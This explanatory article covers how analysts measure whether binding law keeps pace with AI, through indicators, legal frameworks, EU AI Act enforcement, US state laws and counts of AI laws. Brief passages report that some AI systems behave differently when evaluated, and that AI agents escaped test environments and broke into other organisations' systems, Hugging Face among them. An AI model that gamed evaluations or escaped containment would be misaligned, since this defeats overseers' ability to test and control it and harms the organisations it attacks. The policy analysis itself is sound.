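# Measuring the gap between AI capabilities and binding governance authority: indicators, directional trackers and their limits

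## Why people try to measure whether law is keeping up with AI

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems gain new abilities within months, while the laws that apply to them have to pass through parliaments, agencies and courts. Research institutes, business schools and campaign groups now publish figures or verdicts comparing the two. A prominent example is the *AI Index*, a yearly survey of the field that began in 2017 and that the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) now produces. HAI says on the index's home page that the 2026 edition shows a "widening gap" between what AI can do and how ready society is to manage it.

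That wording covers much more than law. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), published in April, lists governance frameworks, evaluation methods, education systems and data infrastructure as struggling to keep pace with the technology. *Inside the AI Index* (Lynch, 2026), the institute's own summary, describes a lagging ability to "measure and manage" AI. In November 2026, HAI announced another Stanford study, the third report of the AI100 project, and described it as finding that the technology has outrun governance. The April report's introduction and fifteen top takeaways don't give the gap a size or a unit. "Widening" appears to be an overall reading of many separate charts.

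### What the Stanford claim rests on

Test scores support the claim that AI capabilities are advancing quickly. On OSWorld, which sets AI agents ordinary tasks on a computer, success rose from 12% to about 66%. On Terminal-Bench, which also tests agents on real-world tasks, Lynch reports a rise from 20% in 2025 to 77.3%. AI use has spread too, with 88% of organisations reporting adoption and generative AI reaching about 53% of the population within three years.

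There is no comparable test of preparedness, so the report relies on signs of it. The AI Incident Database, a public record of cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm, logged 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. HAI also looked for reported results for seven leading models on nine tests of qualities such as fairness, security and truthfulness. Developers had not reported most of them, and only Claude Opus 4.5 had results on more than two tests. Average scores on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates AI companies on what they disclose, fell from 58 to 40. Among organisations that had experienced AI incidents, the share rating their response "excellent" fell from 28% to 18%.

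These are reasons for concern, but none of them measures law. Incident counts depend on how many people use AI and how closely journalists look, and the database leans towards English-language media. If AI failed at a constant rate while its use doubled, incidents would also double, whatever legislatures did. The missing test results reflect what developers choose to publish, and Stanford HAI points out that developers run internal safety tests but rarely disclose them in a comparable form.

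The report's findings on law are mixed. Legislative activity grew at every level in 2025. The first prohibitions of the European Union's AI Act took effect, and Japan, South Korea and Italy passed national AI laws, but the United States federal government moved towards deregulation. The share of surveyed businesses without any responsible-AI policy fell from 24% to 11%. The report's co-chairs, Yolanda Gil and Raymond Perrault, write that the data "does not point in a single direction", although they too conclude that the field is growing faster than the systems around it can adapt.

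Even a simple figure can change meaning when it is summarised. The report's highlights say that AI-specific governance roles grew 17% in 2025. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), a column for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, repeats the figure as a sign that the profession is maturing. But in the underlying survey, 17% seems to be the share of organisations that give primary responsibility for AI governance to a dedicated role, up from 14%.

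### From Collingridge's dilemma to the pacing problem

People worried about law failing to keep pace with technology long before current AI. In 1980 the British technology scholar David Collingridge described a dilemma of control. Early in a technology's life, society can still change its course easily but cannot foresee its effects. By the time the effects are clear, firms and users have built so much around the technology that changing it is very expensive. *The Moral Check* (Amin, Zinaida and Mohamad Ali, 2026), a preprint on AI governance, restates this dilemma for AI.

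The length of the lag between AI and the law is by itself a poor guide to whether the law is good, because legislatures face a dilemma. Acting at once shortens the lag but may produce rules against the wrong harms, while legislatures that wait learn more but have less room to act.

Later writers on law and technology used the name "pacing problem" for the blunter claim that innovation accelerates while statutes, agency rules and court review do not, so the gap between them grows. Amin and colleagues present AI capability as growing exponentially and institutional oversight as growing linearly, but their diagram is conceptual. Plotting it with data would require choosing a unit for oversight, and no obvious one exists.

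In *Adapting the Law to Technological Change* (2003), the Australian legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses complained that people who say the law cannot "keep up" usually fail to define what keeping up would mean. She argued that most new technology creates no need for the law to catch up. Killing someone with a newly designed device, for example, is still murder. The same is true of much AI misuse. When the American retailer Joann Fabrics went bankrupt in 2025, scammers put up convincing copies of its website, something AI tools have made much easier. Taking money for goods that never arrive was already fraud, and the harder task is catching the people who do it.

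Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, took the objection further. "Law lags technology" runs together several legal problems that recur from railways to genetic testing to the internet. She sorted them into four groups, two of which also open her blog post *Recurring dilemmas* (2006). The AI examples here are illustrations added to her scheme:

- A new situation may need special rules. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires developers of large AI models to disclose safety protocols and report incidents, duties with no close equivalent for older software.
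- Existing law may apply in an uncertain way. When an AI system causes harm, it may be unclear whether the company that built it or the customer who bought it should answer.
- An existing rule may reach too far or not far enough. A ban on sharing intimate photographs may miss images that no camera took; the US Take It Down Act of May 2025 covers AI-generated ones expressly.
- A rule may become obsolete because the facts it assumes have changed. A rule that let banks accept a customer's voice as proof of identity would lose its point once anyone could clone a voice.

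Each problem needs a different remedy. A single court ruling can settle an uncertainty, an obsolete rule may need repeal, and a new duty needs a legislature to create it and often an agency to enforce it. One figure for "the lag" would average these problems together and hide which public body has to act.

The starting point of the lag is also unclear. *Distinguishing law and behavioral change* (2006), a post from the same online discussion, gives the example of in vitro fertilisation. The first case about harm to an embryo arose from conduct in 1973, about five years before the first child conceived that way was born. An analyst who starts counting at mass adoption will get a shorter lag than one who starts at the first dispute.

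Jones (2017) argues in *Does Technology Drive Law?* that the belief that law cannot keep up with technology has gone unchecked for decades, despite social and historical research on how culture shapes technology. If she is right, the image of law racing technology is misleading, because law and custom help determine which technologies people build.

### Who wants a measure, and for what

These objections have not reduced demand for such measurements, largely because people have decisions to make. Legislators, for example, often have to decide when to act. Colorado's governor signed a law against algorithmic discrimination in hiring, housing and medical care in May 2024. In 2025 the state's legislators tried to narrow it, could not agree on amendments, and delayed key compliance dates to mid-2026 to gain time. A credible assessment of where AI was heading, and of what existing law already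 covered, would have been directly relevant to that choice.

Regulators need to know more than whether the gap is widening. An agency has to decide where to send its inspectors and whether to ask for new powers, so it needs to know which conduct it cannot act against and whether that is because it lacks the power or the staff.

Measuring the gap helps campaigners decide whether to press for new statutes or for enforcement of existing ones, and it gives them a short verdict to use in public argument. They do not all want the same verdict. In December 2025 the White House ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Supporters of that order may agree that state law is catching up with AI and see that as the problem.

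Companies mostly want to know which duties will bind them, where, and from what date. In McKinsey and HAI's survey for the 2026 report, 41% of organisations named regulatory uncertainty as a main obstacle to implementing responsible-AI practices. A dated list of obligations would help such a firm more than a measure of the overall gap, though the overall measure may still influence how early the firm hires compliance staff.

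### The kinds of instrument

So many instruments exist that an online catalogue, *AI Policy Tracker Tracker*, is devoted solely to comparing them. The instruments differ in what they show readers.

| Kind | What the reader gets | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Legal database | Laws, bills or cases with their dates and status | Digital Policy Alert, from which HAI takes its counts of AI laws in G20 countries |
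| Country index | A score or rank for each country | The index by Oxford Insights, covering 195 countries |
| Scorecard | Marks for named companies or governments against a list of criteria | Foundation Model Transparency Index |
| Dashboard | Several figures side by side | City AI Governance Dashboard of the US National League of Cities |
| Clock | One hand, which the publisher moves nearer to midnight or further from it | AI Safety Clock |

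Attempts to measure whether law is keeping up with AI all depend on indicators. An indicator is an observable quantity or coded event that stands for something nobody can observe directly. Analysts can't observe preparedness, for example, so they count reported incidents and argue about how well the count represents it. To build a composite index, they rescale several indicators to a common range, give each a weight and combine them into one number.

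Combining indicators into a single score can hide serious weaknesses. In a weighted average, a country's polished strategy papers can offset its lack of inspectors. Amin and colleagues try to prevent this in their proposed "Moral Check Index" for AI developers by adding pass-or-fail gates, so that one serious safety failure halts a release however well the system scores elsewhere.

Instruments also differ in whether they report a level, such as what a person weighs today, or a direction, such as whether she weighs more than last month. A bathroom scale that always reads three kilos too high gives the wrong level but still shows the right direction, because the error stays the same. If she moves the scale from tile to carpet between weighings, the error can change, which makes the direction unreliable too.

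Vectara, a software company, ranks language models by how often they invent facts when summarising news articles. The top models on its list had error rates of 1.3% to 2.9% in one year's AI Index and 1.8% to 5.4% in the next. The later list covers a different set of models, so the higher rates don't necessarily mean that quality declined.

A directional tracker is an instrument that its makers update repeatedly and that mainly shows which way something is moving. It can be useful without measuring an exact level, but direction alone doesn't show whether the current level is acceptable. Similarly, a person whose scales show that she is losing weight may still weigh too much or may already weigh too little, and she needs a standard of healthy weight to tell which.

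### Why no standard measure exists

There is no agreed standard for judging whether AI law is adequate. Setting one would require deciding which harms regulation should prevent, how much risk may remain and how much innovation may be lost. People disagree on all of this. In a 2025 survey across the 50 US states, about 41% of respondents said federal regulation of AI would not go far enough, 27% said it would go too far, and about a third were unsure. Governments differ as well. In April 2025 Montana enacted a "right to compute", which limits the restrictions that public bodies may place on the lawful use of computing resources, including AI tools. An analyst who wants tighter rules would treat that law as a step back, even though it would add one to a simple count of AI laws.

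The count would also add one for the Texas Responsible AI Governance Act of 2025, which began as a sweeping bill but lost most of its duties for private companies before it passed. Most instruments count this kind of activity because parliaments publish it, which makes it easy to record. Stanford HAI acknowledges that its data on national AI strategies show policy intent, not how well governments carried the strategies out, and that one major law can matter more than dozens of narrow ones.

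Evidence of a law's effects is harder to find. To show that a law changed what developers do, an analyst needs records of inspections, penalties and compliance, and some idea of what developers would have done without the law. *AI Policy Tracker Tracker*, in a copy from May 2026, notes that many trackers list what passed, but systematic coverage of penalties and compliance rates remains limited. It also finds that court cases and their outcomes are poorly covered.

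Better record-keeping would solve only part of this problem, because some of the measurement methods are missing too. Elham Tabassi, a specialist in measurement science on the AI Index steering committee, made this point at the report's Washington presentation in April 2026. According to Zweifel-Keegan, she said that the usual evaluation frameworks come from the physical world, where the things being tested stay fixed and behave predictably. Some AI systems behave differently when they are being evaluated, so a regulator who relies on such a test to judge whether a rule has worked may not be measuring how the system behaves in ordinary use.

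## What counts as binding authority over AI developers

Binding authority is a public body's legal power to require, forbid, inspect or punish conduct by AI developers or deployers, enforceable against their will. Developers build AI models, and deployers use them, as a bank does when it screens loan applicants. To judge whether law is keeping up with AI, an analyst first has to decide what counts as law, because people use the word "governance" for criminal bans, engineering standards, summit declarations and company policies, and only some of these can stop a developer that doesn't want to stop.

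The words "against their will" mean that a regulator asking a company for its safety tests has binding authority only if the company faces a legal penalty for refusing or lying. Courts count as public bodies too. Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent. People can enforce the ban directly in court as well as complain to an authority, according to The Brussels Times in *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

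A voluntary commitment is a promise by a company or state that no court or regulator can enforce as such. Governments make similar promises to each other in political declarations, which can be solemn and detailed but create no legal duty.

Technical standards are harder to classify as binding or non-binding. Standards bodies write them, and following one is optional unless a law or contract requires it. But EU law relies heavily on them. A company that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to comply with the matching legal duty. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that EU lawmakers postponed the duties for "high-risk" AI systems partly because the standards were late.

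Officials can also get their way informally, by hinting at new legislation or offering government contracts. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes a shift from informal influence to binding authority. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees the most capable AI models, could only engage informally with their developers until 2 August 2026, when it gained the power to compel them.

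### Obligation, precision and delegation

*The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000), a paper in international relations, proposed three dimensions for classifying treaties, declarations and informal arrangements. Obligation is the degree to which a rule legally binds the people or states it addresses. Precision is how clearly the rule defines the conduct it requires, allows or forbids. Delegation is how far the parties have given courts, agencies or other third parties authority to interpret and apply the rule, settle disputes and perhaps make further rules.

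Each dimension is a matter of degree and can vary independently of the others. The 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere is binding and quite precise, but it delegates almost no authority. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, an agreement on security in Europe, is moderately precise and explicitly not binding. An American statute that caps emissions of a pollutant scores high on all three.

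Drafting can weaken an obligation without removing it. Abbott and colleagues describe treaties that require states only to "endeavor" to do something, or that let a state withdraw when it decides its supreme interests are at stake. The same techniques work in AI law. "Developers shall report within 15 days" and "developers shall seek to report where practicable" both appear in a database as reporting duties, but a regulator could rarely penalise anyone under the second.

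Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most capable models must report "serious incidents" to the AI Office without undue delay. Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* points out that the value of this duty depends entirely on how "serious incident" is defined. If the definition excludes near misses, the regulator may never hear of them.

A more precise rule isn't always stricter. In an example from Abbott and colleagues, a sign saying "drive slowly" might slow drivers who normally travel at 50 miles per hour more than a limit of 55 would. Precise rules also become outdated as technology changes. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of "high-performance computers", which it first defined as machines above 195 million theoretical operations per second. Officials had to update the threshold six times within a decade, according to *Concepts in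 Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review that uses the name "governance misspecification" for legal terms that drift from their purpose. AI laws face the same risk. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, and California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26. A developer that finds a way to build an equally capable model with less computing power would fall below both thresholds.

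A vague rule can still be powerful if a strong institution interprets it. The Sherman Act, the American antitrust law of 1890, bans conspiracies "in restraint of trade", and courts have defined that phrase case by case. For this reason, Abbott and colleagues give most weight to obligation, then to delegation and least to precision when they rank types of legal arrangement. They warn that the ranking isn't a strict order. For example, it isn't obvious whether a binding treaty that no institution has the authority to interpret is more or less law-like than a detailed but non-binding plan administered by an agency.

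Their concept doesn't cover how strict a rule is or whether anyone obeys it, though people often mix both into it. They argue that if compliance were part of the definition, nobody could ask whether legalization increases compliance. The same reasoning supports recording legal power and its effects separately in an instrument that tracks AI law.

Binding authority, as defined here, is stricter than legalization in that it requires a public body that can enforce the rules. Abbott and colleagues deliberately moved away from the view that law needs a sovereign who can impose it by force, because almost no international institution would pass that test. AI developers, unlike states, operate under governments that have courts and police, so it is reasonable to ask whether a public body can make them comply. A treaty on AI would therefore count only once such a body could enforce its duties against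 developers.

The stricter test can miss early signs of binding authority, since soft rules sometimes develop into hard ones. Abbott and Snidal (2000), in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, found that states and firms often prefer weaker or vaguer arrangements for good reasons. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer was binding but had little substance, and two years later the Montreal Protocol added detailed rules. Ignoring the convention would have meant missing an early sign of those rules, although it was too weak to count as full authority in 1985.

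### From enactment to changed conduct

Legal authority over AI builds up in stages that can be years apart. A tracker that records only when a law passes will therefore look very different from one that records only when a fine is issued. The example below follows these stages for the AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots and AI agents.

| Stage | What an analyst records | EU rules on general-purpose models |
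|---|---|---|
| Enacted | Lawmakers adopt the text | 2024 |
| In force | Developers owe the duty | 2 August 2025; two years later for models already on the market |
| Powers exercisable | A public body may demand, inspect or penalise | 2 August 2026 |
| Regulator staffed and able to evaluate models | It has the people, access and methods | In part |
| Powers used | It takes a formal step towards a developer | August 2026, first requests for information |
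| Conduct changed | Developers act differently because of the rule | Not established |

A law that is "in force" may not yet bind developers. The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but developers of general-purpose models had no obligations under it for another year. According to EUbusiness, models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. An analyst therefore has to check which duties apply to which developer, and for which model, on a given date.

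A regulator's staffing is easier to record than its ability to oversee developers. Christoph describes the AI Office's unit for the riskiest models as small, and cites a recommendation by the think tank Pour Demain that the Office have at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The Office can also draw on a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts and a newly appointed lead scientific adviser, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). But even a fully staffed office could lack the means to check what a developer tells it. Rost (2026) argues in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that oversight rests on the assumption that the overseer can evaluate the system, and that this assumption weakens when models detect a test and adjust their behaviour.

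The last stage, changed conduct, requires evidence about developers, which is often ambiguous. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that in August 2026 the AI Office wrote to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. The duty to publish had applied to new models for a year, so it had apparently failed to change what many companies did. But some of them may have offered only older models, for which summaries are not due until 2027.

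Authority doesn't always move through the stages in order. The AI Office used its powers while it was still short of staff, and governments can return authority to an earlier stage by repealing a law or postponing its duties. A tracker that only adds stages will miss these reversals and show only progress.

### The EU's powers over general-purpose models

The AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and summarise its training content. Providers of the most advanced models must also deal with risks of large-scale harm, including cyberattacks and loss of control over the AI.

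Christoph describes how the Commission's powers escalate. It can first request documents and information under Article 91. If these are not enough, or the Scientific Panel raises an alert about systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself under Article 92, which may include access to source code. It can then request changes under Article 93. The official text on the European Commission's *Article 93* page also allows the Commission to ask a provider to restrict a model's availability, or to withdraw or recall the model.

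Requests have legal force because a provider that breaks the rules risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph puts 3% at more than €9 billion. He also explains that a provider can offer commitments during talks about a systemic risk, which the Commission can then make legally binding. An analyst should date that authority from the Commission's decision, since the provider could withdraw the offer until then.

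The Commission used these powers within weeks. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first formal requests to 24 August 2026, while Mondaq gives 29 August. One set of requests covered safety, security, outside evaluation and monitoring of models after release. The other went to the companies without training-data summaries.

The strength of this step is less clear than its date. Mätzler reports that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". Mondaq explains that where the AI Office supervises finished AI systems, a simple request creates no duty to reply, although a company that replies can be fined for misleading answers. For models, by contrast, Article 91 gives the Commission power to require documents. Two people coding the same letter could therefore reasonably disagree about whether the Commission had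 compelled anyone.

The next step followed incidents in which AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, escaped their test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. One target was Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In October 2026, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* described the EU as investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, and Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* also reported an investigation.

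Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, later described enforcement more cautiously, saying on a visit to Lisbon that the first actions are always requests for information and that investigations are also possible (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). On 6 November, the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, asking how many incidents had occurred and which had happened in Europe. Virkkunen said that the companies had been reporting incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission had learned of some from the press. As of early December 2026 there appears to be no public record of a formal non-compliance case or a fine against a model provider.

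Four months without a fine is weak evidence of how the Commission will use its powers. The risk and transparency duties in the EU's Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms, began to apply to the largest platforms in August 2023. Christoph notes that the Commission opened proceedings against X within months, but that none of its early cases led to a fine in the first year.

The incidents also exposed a dispute about what the Commission's powers cover. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act applies only to models on the market, and the agents that escaped were still being tested. A Commission official told the press that the rules don't apply during testing but do apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Punto Informatico expects this reading to lead to the first legal clashes with companies. Until a court decides, an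 analyst can record firm authority over released models and contested authority over unreleased ones from the same developer.

Meanwhile, the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, has postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in areas such as recruitment, credit scoring, education and policing, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices, toys and lifts. The EU postponed them because the standards were late and there were delays in setting up national authorities. Legal 500 stresses that the new dates are fixed, so companies can't count on further delay if the standards are late again. High-risk systems already in use when the rules start to apply will generally be exempt unless their design changes significantly.

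The Omnibus postponed deadlines, but it also added the ban on AI-generated sexual images that took effect in December. Breaches can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. The law would therefore count as a step back in a tally of dates and a step forward in a tally of prohibitions.

### State laws in the United States

California has the most developed American rules for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given date. SB 53, whose main duties took effect on 1 January 2026, requires frontier developers to disclose safety protocols and report incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Large developers must also follow the safety framework they publish. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. AB 2013, which took effect on the same day, requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary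 of their training data.

These are binding duties with a public enforcer, but they give the state weaker means of enforcement than the EU has. SB 53 gives no Californian agency a general power to demand access to a model and test it, so the state depends largely on developers' disclosures, whistleblowers' reports and incidents that become visible.

New York's RAISE Act also imposes safety and reporting duties on frontier developers. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, and developers have had to register since November 2026, as WXXI News reported in *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce* (2026). In December 2026, a tracker should record the Act as enacted but its main duties as not yet in force.

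Illinois has enacted SB 315, which will require audits from 2028. Unlike disclosure rules, an audit requirement means that somebody has to check the developer's account against evidence. The requirement has not yet taken effect, so nobody can judge how thorough the audits will be.

All three states could lose some of this authority to Congress. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an online forum post, discusses the proposed federal FRONTIER Act, which would override state rules on transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. The sponsor's summary lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 among the laws the bill would displace. The post also warns that, because of a drafting flaw, the bill's ban on state rules could survive even if a court struck down its own transparency duties, leaving developers with neither federal nor state transparency rules to follow.

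### Promises, and testing without compulsion

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord, described in the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Of the three dimensions, it ranks low on obligation, however detailed its terms become.

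A tracker has to record legal status as well as activity. An auditor under the accord might ask a company the same questions as an auditor under Illinois law, and might even do a better job. But the company could dismiss the accord's auditor without breaking the law, though it would be breaking a promise.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, can test frontier models but has no statutory power to demand a model, order changes or block a release. It evaluates models with their developers' cooperation, sometimes before release. In September 2026, for instance, The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reported AISI's results on a pre-release version of OpenAI's leading model.

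AISI therefore has the technical ability an enforcement agency would need, but has gone through none of the legal stages that normally come first. The government's *Artificial intelligence update* of 7 September 2026 listed no bill on frontier AI. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for comprehensive AI legislation and a single regulator. If Parliament gave AISI legal powers, AISI could probably use them sooner than a new agency, which would first have to recruit evaluators.

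Company promises are easier to withdraw. Anthropic had pledged in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development of more capable models if it lacked adequate safeguards, but version 3.0, effective on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic needed no regulator's permission to make the change. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, accuses developers of backsliding on their safety commitments over the past year.

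Rost includes voluntary commitments among six governance arrangements that he rates because he considers them the "actually operative governance mechanism" for the most capable AI, and he argues that leaving them out would bias the comparison towards formal regulation. That is a good reason to include them in a survey of everything that influences developers, but it doesn't make them binding. If a tracker combines voluntary commitments and laws in one total, new commitments could hide the loss of an enforceable duty. Listing the two separately keeps the information without that risk.

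Some promises also gain legal force because a law refers to them. Under SB 53, a large developer can face penalties for breaking its own published safety framework, so any pledge it writes into the framework becomes enforceable. This protection is limited because the developer can amend the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons. In the EU, developers can choose whether to sign the Code of Practice for general-purpose models, but the underlying duties are mandatory. Christoph reports that companies that don't sign, such as Meta, can expect more requests for information.

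### Dormant authority

Many powers that could apply to AI come from laws that were not written for it. Some are in routine use. Rost notes that by early 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised more than 1,250 medical devices that use AI or machine learning, under a regime that also lets it order recalls. When the EU's ban on AI-generated sexual images took effect, the Commission used the older Digital Services Act to question Google, Apple and Meta about apps that produce them. Legal authority is dormant when it could reach AI developers but officials have not used it that way, or have stopped using it.

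*Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024), a memo from the Institute for Law & AI, is the fullest inventory for the United States. It examines which existing statutes could help the government track and license advanced chips, the training of frontier models and their release. It lists the Defense Production Act, export controls and the consumer protection powers of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) among the most promising. The Atomic Energy Act and a section of the Communications Act of 1934 are among the more doubtful.

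The Defense Production Act shows that the president can create and remove a binding duty without any change to the statute behind it. Congress passed the Act during the Korean War to direct industry towards defence needs. One section lets the president collect information from companies, and the Commerce Department had mostly used it to survey particular industries. It had last surveyed the AI sector in 1994. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 used the Act to require developers of powerful models to report on their training, security and safety tests, and by late January 2024 the department said it had begun to require such reports. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which ended the reporting duty.

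Ignoring such powers would understate what governments can do. As Bennett Moses argued about new technology in general, existing law often already covers new conduct. Older powers can also take effect faster, because an agency doesn't have to wait for a legislature. CSET's *Governing AI with Existing Authorities* argues that relying on existing powers is the most effective approach to safe AI, at least in the near term. Tech Policy Press' *A Roadmap for Regulating High-Risk AI Under Existing US Law*, written by two advocacy organisations, criticises regulators for letting important tools "sit idle". If so, part of the apparent gap in the law exists because regulators aren't using the powers they have, and a new statute might not fix that.

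The first argument against counting them is that nobody knows whether a court would accept a new use of an old power until an agency tries it. The Defense Production Act could in theory let the government direct scarce chips to developers that meet safety conditions. But the Institute for Law & AI memo calls that an unprecedentedly aggressive use, and notes that no administration has used the relevant power to allocate resources since the end of the Cold War. During the COVID-19 pandemic, officials used a related power, but to speed up the production of masks and ventilators rather than to restrain an industry.

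It is also difficult to decide which powers to count. Bullock and colleagues deliberately included remote possibilities, and their short answer to whether existing powers could provide comprehensive oversight of frontier AI is "no". If an analyst counts every statute that might apply to AI, the total will depend as much on how creatively the statutes are read as on how much power the state has. Existing powers can also lapse. The Defense Production Act's last renewal before the memo ran to September 2025, so anyone who lists it today has to check what Congress has done since.

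A sensible compromise for a directional tracker is to list dormant powers separately and record a change when an official uses one, a court rules on it or a legislature lets it expire. Export controls on advanced chips would already count as authority in use, since the United States requires licences for many exports to China. Reuters reported in *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) that an FTC official had confirmed an industry-wide investigation on 30 September. The agency had begun to use its existing legal powers on frontier developers.

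## How laws and institutions are turned into scores

Comparing law with AI capability requires deciding what to count, because law has no natural unit. Some analysts count laws, which is the simplest approach. Others sort documents by legal force, score whole countries, or score how well each text covers a list of risks. Every result depends on both the law and the rule for turning it into a number, and some apparent trends come mostly from the rule.

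### Counting laws

The best-known count, in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), covers AI-related laws that G20 countries enacted between 2016 and 2025. The United States enacted the most, with 25, followed by South Korea with 17. Japan, France and Italy each enacted nine or ten. In 2025, G20 countries enacted 11 in total.

Our World in Data's *Cumulative AI-related bills passed into law since 2016, as of 2025* (2026) republishes the series and explains the coding rule. Software searches legislative websites for terms such as "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning". AI tools then analyse the texts, and people check the results. The total includes each enacted law once and excludes bills still under debate.

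A count of laws gives the US Take It Down Act, which created criminal penalties and requires platforms to remove reported intimate images within 48 hours, the same weight as Japan's 2025 AI law, which promotes research and requires a national AI plan. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) also notes that the US National Defense Authorization Act can combine many AI provisions that began as separate bills but still counts as one law.

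The series also leaves out a lot of binding law. China's total is one, although its regulators have issued mandatory rules on generative AI and on labelling AI-made content. Those rules are probably missing because agencies wrote them and the count relies on legislative records. The EU is a member of the G20 but has no bar in the chart, so the AI Act doesn't appear to count, even though Italy's 2025 law supplementing it does.

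Stanford HAI counts American state laws separately. States enacted fewer than 10 AI-related laws in 2020 and 150 in 2025. California has passed 62 since 2016, more than twice as many as any other state, while Missouri and Rhode Island have passed none. The G20 chart leaves out these state laws and shows 25 American laws over ten years, a sixth of the number that states enacted in 2025 alone.

Stanford HAI's counts of AI laws are hard to use for trends because the method changed between editions. The 2025 edition searched the laws of 116 countries and territories and found 204 that mentioned AI, including 40 from 2024. The 2026 edition covers only the G20, and Stanford HAI notes other changes in method too. Between the two editions, the total for the United States fell from 27 to 25 and Russia's from 20 to 5, even though the newer figures include an extra year. Japan's rose from 4 to 10. The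 yearly total drops from 40 laws for 2024 in the older edition to 11 for 2025 in the newer one, but much of that drop could come from the smaller set of countries.

The cumulative chart can only rise or stay level, even when governments repeal laws. The yearly chart can fall, but it counts about 11 laws a year across the G20, so a few votes moving from December to January could reverse its direction. Our World in Data expects the next update in April 2027, so neither chart can track monthly changes.

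### Sorting documents by legal force

Separating binding texts from non-binding ones should make a count more informative. MIT's *AI Governance Map* does this for AGORA, an archive of AI laws, bills and policies from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The unit is the document. A language model read about 1,000 of them and put each into one of three classes, which MIT defines as follows:

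- Hard law creates legal obligations that a court or administrative authority can enforce.
- Soft law consists of principles, declarations, guidelines and standards that depend on voluntary adherence or on pressure to conform.
- "Other" covers companies' internal policies and hybrid arrangements such as regulatory sandboxes, in which firms try out products under a regulator's supervision.

The vast majority of the documents fall under hard law, a class based on the type of document, regardless of whether it was enacted. Legislatures have enacted only 43% of the hard-law documents. Another 46% are defunct, and the rest are still proposals. A bill to license AI developers that died in committee would count as hard law, even though it binds nobody. Keeping only the enacted documents would exclude such bills, but enactment is just the first stage of authority.

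The archive also limits what the map can show. MIT warns that AGORA consists mostly of English-language US government documents, most of them federal, and doesn't represent AI governance worldwide. MIT's researchers also found that the language model tended to mark documents as covering a topic when they only used governance vocabulary. If the publisher switched to a newer model without reclassifying the old documents, differences between the models could look like changes in the law.

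A second collection, described in Igarapé Institute's *Governance Gaps* (2025), shows almost the opposite. It contains 734 AI policy instruments from 78 countries and regional organisations. Only 12 are laws and 12 are binding agreements, together about 3% of the total. (The institute gives 4%, apparently because it added two rounded percentages.) Government programmes, recommendations and voluntary commitments account for 80%.

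The two results are compatible because the collections cover different material. The Igarapé Institute, a Brazilian think tank, collected programmes, national strategies and company principles from around the world, while AGORA holds mainly American government documents. The share of documents that are binding depends heavily on how many non-binding ones the collector looked for, so it's a poor measure of how much binding authority exists.

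Even the number of AI laws depends on the definition. Up to the end of 2024, Stanford HAI counted 204, while the Igarapé Institute's database had 12. The institute considered only three of the 12 both active and comprehensive: the EU AI Act, China's interim measures on generative AI, and Peru's Law 31814. Stanford's keyword search finds any statute that mentions AI, whereas the institute's three regulate the development and use of AI directly.

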